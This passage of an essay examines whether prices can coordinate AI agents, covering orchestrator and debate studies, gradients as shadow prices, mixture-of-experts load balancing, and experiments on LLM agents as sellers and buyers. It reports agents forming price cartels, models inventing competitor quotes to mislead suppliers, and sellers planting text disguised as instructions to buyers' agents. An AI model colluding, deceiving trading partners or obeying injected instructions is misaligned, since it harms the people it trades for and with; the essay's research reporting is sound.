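Qi and colleagues argue against using an orchestrator, a central program or model that assigns tasks to the other agents, because it becomes a bottleneck and has more to keep track of as the group grows. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an orchestrator matters in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, giving single agents and several kinds of team the same tools, prompts and computing budget. An orchestrator divided the task and combined the results in the centralised teams, while the agents in the decentralised teams all debated with one another until they agreed.

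| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

The orchestrator and the debate scored within five points of each other on all five of these benchmarks, while the kind of task mattered far more. Financial analysis splits easily, since one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings, but crafting does not. A single agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and makes the object. In the team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

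Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work agents' coordination failures caused. Their index was 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 in a debate and 17.2 when agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. These figures are weaker evidence for central checking than they appear, because the index did not predict performance once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams, and actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

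Adding agents tended not to help once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a benchmark, although debate on the office tasks was an exception. With a threshold like this, teams of agents, including those organised as markets, have less to add as models improve. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved. An orchestrator can easily keep track of eight agents, and the *Economy of Minds* societies had only 10 to 17, whereas Hayek's argument concerned millions of people.

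None of the teams in Kim and colleagues' study used prices, so the study cannot show how a market would have performed, but it does show that large gains are possible without one. The financial tasks appear to come from the same benchmark that Qi and colleagues used, and the orchestrator's gain of 28 points is larger than any gain the economy achieved there. This comparison is rough because the models, tools and test questions differed.

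Agents can also exchange market-like signals without buying anything. In *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), six AI agents ran fishing companies on a shared sea. When they told each other their decisions and reasoning, they overfished and the fish stock stayed at 29. When they instead exchanged "sensitivities", statements of how their decisions would change if conditions did, the stock recovered to 701 and total profit rose from $25,324 to $44,100. A sensitivity resembles a demand curve because it describes what an agent would do in circumstances that have not arisen. In a supply-chain game, the same method reduced costs, but not to the $2,619 that Chopra calculated for a central controller with full information.

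### Gradients as prices

Most neural networks may already have something like prices, because gradient training measures how much a small change in each part would improve the overall result. A shadow price measures nearly the same thing for a limited resource.

*Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* uses a supply chain for plastic boxes to explain the connection. In a simpler version, the first firm turns x units of gas into 2√x units of ethylene, the second turns a units of ethylene into 4√a units of plastic, and the third makes three boxes from each unit of plastic. Each box sells for $1, and the first firm uses 4 units of gas.

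| Firm | Input | Output | Output from one more unit of input | Price of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8 plastic | 24 boxes | 3 boxes | $3 |
| Second | 4 ethylene | 8 plastic | About 1 plastic | $3 |
| First | 4 gas | 4 ethylene | About 0.5 ethylene | $1.50 |

In a competitive market, a firm buys more of an input until the last unit earns only what it costs. A unit of plastic makes three boxes that sell for $1 each, so it costs $3. A unit of ethylene makes about one unit of plastic, so it also costs about $3, and gas costs half as much. Each input's price is the price of the product it goes into, multiplied by how much extra product one more unit of the input makes. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, does the same multiplication at each layer of a network, working backward from the output.

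*price recursion is the rational theory of reward* turns this into a theorem. For a chain of firms, the shadow prices are exactly the gradients that backpropagation would calculate. If each firm adjusts its own methods to raise its profit at those prices, it makes the same adjustment that gradient training would. Suppose the second firm finds a way to make 4.1√a units of plastic. Its 4 units of ethylene then yield 0.2 more units of plastic, which earn it $0.60. The chain makes 0.6 more boxes, also worth $0.60, and the firm doesn't need to know about the boxes to make this improvement.

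The theorem explains why a network can train billions of parts together without an auction. But the prices come from software, not trade. The software calculates them with access to every layer, so Hayek's knowledge problem hardly arises. There is also no incentive problem, because the layers have no budgets and nothing to gain from false reports. An earlier paper, *Cortical prediction markets* (2014), does treat model neurons as self-interested agents. It shows that simplified neurons maximise a proper scoring rule, and proposes a way for them to pass incentives back to one another.

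Gradients also describe only small changes. They show which way to adjust an existing layer, but not whether a completely different one would be better. An auction can compare whole alternatives, even when the parts exchange text or belong to different companies, so that no software can trace a gradient through them. A market is most useful in those cases.

### Paying agents the gradient

In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence (MBI)*, Grassi (2025) proposes using gradients as incentives for self-interested agents. A planner defines a loss, a number that measures how far the whole system is from its goal. Each agent receives a signal equal to the rate at which the loss would fall if that agent did slightly more. Grassi claims this "differentiable price mechanism" guarantees that each agent does best for itself by doing what is best for the system, whatever the others do.

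In the paper's example, two agents must together produce a target amount, and anything the first agent makes carries a penalty, so the best plan is for the second agent to make everything. If the target is 10 and the first agent makes nothing, the second agent's signal is 20 − 2x when it makes x units. The signal falls from 12 at 4 units to zero at 10. This works well as an instruction, because an obedient agent would keep producing until the signal reached zero.

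The signal fails as a payment because an agent would be better off leaving the job undone. Grassi defines an agent's benefit as the signal minus its costs, so an agent that made 10 units would receive nothing, while one that made none would receive 20.

The proof avoids this problem by changing the payment halfway through from the signal to its integral, the total that builds up as the agent increases its output from zero. This total equals the whole reduction in loss the agent has caused. In the example it is 20x − x², which is highest at 10 units.

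Even then the incentives are wrong when work is costly, because the proof subtracts the agent's costs twice. Suppose a single agent has the same target of 10 and making x units costs it x². The loss, which in Grassi's definition includes costs, is (x − 10)² + x², and the best output is 5. An agent that received the reduction in this loss and also paid its own costs would make only 3.33 units. Leaving its costs out of the payment would bring output back to 5. Economists call this rule the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which pays agents for their effect on everybody else.

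Another fix would be to treat the gradient as a price per unit. At the best output, each extra unit reduces the shortfall part of the loss by 10, so the planner could pay 10 per unit, and the agent would choose to make 5. But if the agent knows that the price falls as it produces more, it will again make only 3.33 units to keep the price up. Like other prices, this one leads to the best output only when agents are too small to influence it or don't try to.

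Grassi also assumes that the planner can verify what an extra unit costs each agent, which is much of the information a price is supposed to make unnecessary. Hiding the simulated agents' costs raised the loss by up to 30 percent. Another version sets incentives using the planner's expectations about costs. The method guarantees the best result only for smooth, convex problems, so it suits engineering systems whose parts follow instructions far better than AI agents with their own interests.

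### A price for each expert

Many of the largest language models contain a simpler price. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores for it. Without correction, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then get more training and score even higher, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but the penalty also interferes with learning to predict text.

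In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave each expert a number called a bias, which the router adds to the expert's scores when choosing experts. After each batch of text, the program subtracts 0.001 from the bias of every expert that received more than the average number of tokens and adds 0.001 to the bias of the others. A falling bias works like a rising price. The bias affects only the choice of expert, not the weight the model gives to the expert's output.

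Suppose four tokens each need one of two experts, and each expert should receive two.

| Token | Score with expert A | Score with expert B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Without a bias, expert A gets the first three tokens. Once the bias sets A's price between 0.2 and 0.5 above B's, token 3 moves to B and the loads are equal. Moving token 3 lowers the total score least, from 3.0 to 2.8, which is the best any equal split can achieve. If similar batches kept arriving, the program would reach a price in that range after about 100 of them.

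In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72 percent more than an equal share of the load under the older penalty, and 4 percent more with the bias. The model with the bias also predicted text slightly better. The size of the bias adjustment mattered, much as it did for the robot's coordinator. At 0.0001 the loads took too long to even out, and at 0.01 the biases kept fluctuating.

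In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2025) showed that this rule is a standard method for finding shadow prices. The problem is to match tokens with experts to maximize the total score while giving every expert the same load. Apart from its sign, each bias is the shadow price of one expert's load limit. In a simplified setting, they proved that the rule moves tokens only from overloaded experts to underloaded ones, and that once loads are close to balanced, they stay that way. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method to train its V3 and V4 models.

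Other papers interpret it the same way. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) derives a similar adjustment from the same kind of matching problem, and *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls the multiplier an expert's "price". But the price may not be enough alone. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that models with only the bias did worse than models with the older penalty, and that combining the bias with a weaker penalty worked better.

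This is the clearest case of a price coordinating the parts of an AI system, and it involves no market. The experts have no goals and own nothing, and the designers chose the equal loads, which didn't arise from any participant's plans. An earlier method assigned tokens through a shortened auction, but engineers dropped the bidding and kept the price as a bias. Han and Zhong explain that running many rounds of bidding for every layer and batch takes too long, whereas a bias needs only one quick adjustment.

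### How to separate prices from selection

According to John, Qi and his colleagues plan to compare three ways of using the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model more time for each problem, and dividing the work among a larger group of agents. The comparison would show whether societies of agents are worth the computation they use, but a society could do better than the other two for reasons unrelated to prices.

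A test of whether prices matter could start with four economies that use the same model, starting prompts and number of model calls.

| Who acts | New agents come from the rich and the bankrupt | New agents come from the same number chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The highest bidder | Full economy | Auction without selection |
| A random agent among those that wake up | Selection without an auction | Neither |

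Since payments also determine which agents become rich, a fifth economy should keep selection but remove money. It could select agents by the average final reward on the tasks they took part in. If it performed as well as the full economy, that would suggest payments assign credit no better than simple record-keeping does.

The test would need far more than 20 questions. It would take about 1,900 per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference at the usual significance level, or somewhat fewer if all versions answered the same questions, and MATH has enough problems for this. The researchers would also have to train each version many times, because the best run can be 13 points above the mean.

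These comparisons would still not test how prices respond when something becomes scarcer, which is what prices are supposed to do best. *Economy of Minds* sells only the right to act next, and its bids are fixed. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* mentions a proposal to divide that right into separate goods, as in ordinary markets. Researchers could sell web searches and model calls separately, let agents revise their bids, and train the society as before. They would then stop all agent births, deaths and rewriting, and halve the supply of searches.

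From that point only the prices and the agents' responses to them could change. If prices coordinate the agents, searches should become more expensive, the agents that need them least should cut back, and the group should lose fewer points than an identical group in which a program rations searches equally. A third group should have an orchestrator that reads every agent's request and then hands out the searches. If the orchestrator did just as well as the prices, the next step would be to add agents until it could no longer read all the requests, and see whether prices could still coordinate the group.

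## Do AI agents trade as the theory requires?

In Lyons's account, a pencil seller who raises prices without cause loses customers to rivals, which keeps prices accurate. This depends on rivals undercutting prices that are too high, buyers comparing offers, and agents pursuing the interests of the people they trade for. Researchers have tested each of these conditions with AI agents, mostly in simulated markets.

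### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to punish a price cut. In a market that economists often use to test for this, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. At the competitive price of $1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price, and each makes about $22 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92 and make about $34 from each.

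If both firms charge $1.92, either could cut its price to $1.66 and make about $41 until the other responded. But if the other then dropped to $1.47, the first could do no better than match it, and both would make $22. The first firm would gain about $7 once, then lose about $11 in each period that both charged $1.47.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that programs can learn this pattern by themselves. Their sellers used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future profit each price will bring in each situation. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited period, then gradually raised prices again. The result also held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs and uncertain conditions.

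Prices like these are less informative as well as higher. Suppose a material becomes scarcer, which raises the cost of each product from $1 to $1.10. Competing firms would raise their price by 9 cents, to $1.56. A monopolist would raise it by only 3 cents, to $1.95, because customers already paying so much would buy far less if the price went much higher. Firms that price like a monopolist therefore hide most of the cost increase from their customers, so the customers have little reason to switch to something else.

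Not every learning program keeps prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard programs in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They paired each program with every other and with a copy of itself. After ten million periods, prices had reached roughly the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings.

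### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes a long time to train, and competitors can easily exploit it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested GPT-4, which needs no training in the market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote plans for its next decision. The prompts instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was also a program.

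One version of the instructions included a warning against actions that would "undermine profitability". Another included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first version in February 2026, using a newer model, GPT-5.2.

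| | Average price | Profit per firm each period |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, warned against undermining profitability | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| Monopoly level | $1.92 | $33.75 |

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to early points in the GPT-4 runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose a price again. The new price was on average about 4 cents higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about 4 cents. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but their opposite effects show that the sentences' content mattered.

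In practice, the agents seem to have punished price cuts only mildly. When one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower under the first version of the instructions, and about a fifth of a cent lower under the second. A reaction this small would not make a price cut unprofitable. Unless the agents respond much more strongly to large cuts, the prospect of a price war did more to keep prices high than actual retaliation.

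The agents' fear of price wars also did not respond to incentives as theory predicts. An agent that cares less about future profit should worry less about punishment and undercut more. When Fish and colleagues told the agents that early profit is better than late profit, the average price stayed at about $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

A firm could still gain by choosing more competitive instructions. When each firm used a different version of the instructions, the agent whose version mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more than its rival, but both prices remained above the competitive level.

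Bids in an auction can be misleading too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid, as in Baum's Hayek machine. Competition should push the bids up to the item's value. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the value, which left the auctioneer with 77 percent. When told that higher bids win more often, the agents paid the auctioneer almost 99 percent.

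Sellers can also arrive at high prices by mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this can happen when sellers estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best under it. The paper also cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice, including research on US rental housing.

### Cartels in a simulated business

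Agents that can message each other sometimes openly agree on prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several language models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and transfer money. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there to fix prices.

In a contest in July 2026, three models from different companies were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch report). This kind of competition barely corrects the price, because undercutting by one cent is enough to attract the customers. The price stays 64 cents above the cost of the drink until the others undercut in turn.

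Such agreements often collapsed. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed minimum prices and dividing up the products. Despite breaking the most truces, it finished behind Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

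Andon Labs has instructed models in this benchmark to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. The contests are therefore good evidence that models can form cartels when an owner demands profit, but they are a poor guide to how often models would do so under ordinary instructions.

### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to test how well agents shop. In the larger version, 100 agents buy for customers and 300 sell for businesses. A customer might want tacos from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth a fixed amount to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. The market's score is the total value of the successful orders minus everything the customers paid.

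The best possible score in the restaurant market was about 2,200, according to a summary in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. GPT-5 scored about 2,000 when each search returned three results. The leading models also beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The rule ignored seating and music, which a buyer could not learn from the price.

With 100 search results instead of three, however, scores fell by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 4 percent for GPT-4o. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its score still fell.

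The agents also tended to accept the first offer. In a test with three competing offers, GPT-4o took the first one every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent. The lowest rate was 60 percent, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 choices. Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if later ones are unlikely to be better. But if sellers know buyers behave this way, they have less reason to make good offers.

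Suppose 100 buyers would each pay up to $20 for a meal that costs $8 to make. Two restaurants charge $10, get 50 buyers each and make $100 profit each. If every buyer compares prices, a restaurant that raises its price to $20 loses them all. If 90 buyers instead take the first offer they receive, and half of those offers come from that restaurant, it keeps 45 buyers and makes $540. Doubling the price would raise its profit even if only a fifth of the buyers took the first offer. The higher price would not reflect a shortage of meals, and the restaurants would compete to answer quickly rather than to charge less.

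Some sellers in the simulation could win sales without a good offer. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used the fake instructions. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

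### Bargaining for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted items and haggled in a chat channel without asking the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

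Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

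In one case, a seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent. The bicycle was equally scarce both times, so the $27 difference came only from how the agents bargained. This problem is worse for second-hand goods, because there may be only one bicycle for sale and few people who want it. If many similar bicycles were for sale, a buyer with a weak agent could find another seller, as long as the agent looked for one.

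Participants didn't seem to notice when they had a weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Some people may have noticed a difference, but at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. In an ordinary market they would see only one result, so they would have even less chance of discovering that another agent could have done better.

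An agent can also serve its owner by deceiving the parties it trades with. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers in the vending simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. A supplier can learn something about how scarce its goods are from a real quote, so an invented one misleads it. The supplier can refuse to sell at a loss, but it may still cut a price that was accurate.

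### Many copies of one model

Markets can be more accurate than the people in them because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose a price is the average of traders' estimates, and each estimate is typically wrong by $10. With 100 traders whose errors are independent, the price is typically wrong by only $1. But if the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.25, the price is typically wrong by about $5. Even a million such traders would be no more accurate than four independent ones. Agents that run on the same model may well make correlated errors, since they have the same training and may misread evidence in the same way.

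Similar agents may also find it easier to keep prices high together. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with open-source language models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level when the sellers were alike, 10 percent above it when they differed in patience, and 7 percent above it when they had unequal access to data. Adding more sellers, or having a language model compete with a Q-learning program, also broke up the collusion. But collusion survived a difference in model size. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed with one of 14 billion, one led on price and the other followed.

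These experiments show that similarity can help sellers coordinate, but they do not measure whether copies misjudge a value in the same way. A direct test could give each trader a different, slightly misleading clue about an item's value, then compare markets of copies of one model with markets that mix many models. If the traders' errors were independent, the price should be about ten times as accurate with 100 traders as with one. If accuracy stopped improving after a few copies but kept improving as traders were added to the mixed market, the shared model would be the cause.

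However, mixing models may not remove every shared error. In the Microsoft simulation, models from several companies strongly preferred the first offer, so an owner could not avoid the problem just by switching supplier. In the July vending contest, models from three companies agreed on a minimum price, although the agreement did not last.

### Better rules and newer models

Defenders of markets can blame these failures on bad market design. In some double auctions, even traders that made random offers captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Market rules and the information available to agents also matter for language models, as Bichler and colleagues showed by changing how a model set its prices.

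In one set-up, the model received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high even when their products were identical. In another, the model received only a summary of its own results. Every 25 periods it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program drew prices at random according to those probabilities. When both sellers used this set-up, prices soon fell to nearly the competitive level.

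The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with similar but not identical products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. The model discussed the rival in at least 96 percent of its notes when it could see the full history and the rival's prices, but in at most 6 percent with summarised history and hidden prices. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

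This remedy would be difficult to apply to a real market. Sellers choose their own software, and a shop that shows its prices to buyers can hardly hide them from a rival posing as a buyer. Hiding prices would also keep sellers from learning what has become scarce, and conveying that information is a main reason to have a price system. But some sellers might adopt the more competitive set-up voluntarily. When paired with each of four standard learning programs, a seller using it earned over 70 percent of the pair's combined profit, mostly by undercutting its rival.

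New competitors are a more practical remedy for collusion. In one of Bichler and colleagues' tests, a learning program kept its price just below a language model's high price and earned 71 percent of the combined profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell. Adding sellers also broke up collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

Better rules could help buyers as well. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible score. A market could also collect all the offers before showing any of them, so sellers would gain nothing by answering first. Reputation systems and bonds could discourage fake awards and invented quotes, but only if somebody checks such claims.

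Evidence that newer models trade better is mixed. In the Microsoft simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted tricks that worked on the older GPT-4o, but it still accepted the first offer almost every time. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. Within two weeks of that report, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 was the only model to start fixing prices in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

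Greater skill might even make sellers less competitive. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others preferred to undercut competitors and overestimated how much they would gain. More capable buying agents could counter this by comparing more offers, but only if buyers can get agents as good as the sellers'.

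### A test of informative prices

The level of prices in a market of AI agents doesn't show whether they carry information about scarcity, since high prices could still respond to it and low prices could fail to. To test this, researchers would need to know the sellers' real costs and change them without telling the buyers. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, raising both firms' costs from $1 to $1.10 should raise the price by about 9 cents if the firms compete, and by about 3 cents if they price like a monopolist. If only one firm's costs rose, its price should rise relative to the other's, and buyers' agents should move some of their orders to the other firm.

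The researchers would also have to change things unrelated to scarcity, such as the wording of the instructions, the order in which offers arrive, or the model that runs each agent. Prices should stay almost the same. GPT-4 would fail this part of the test, because its prices changed substantially with the wording of the instructions while costs stayed at $1.

The test should include both buyers and sellers, many runs, and both single-model and mixed-model markets. An analyst who saw only the prices would then try to tell which runs had higher costs, and by how much. If the analyst could do this reliably, even when the instructions and models also varied, the prices would carry the information that Hayek's users of tin relied on.
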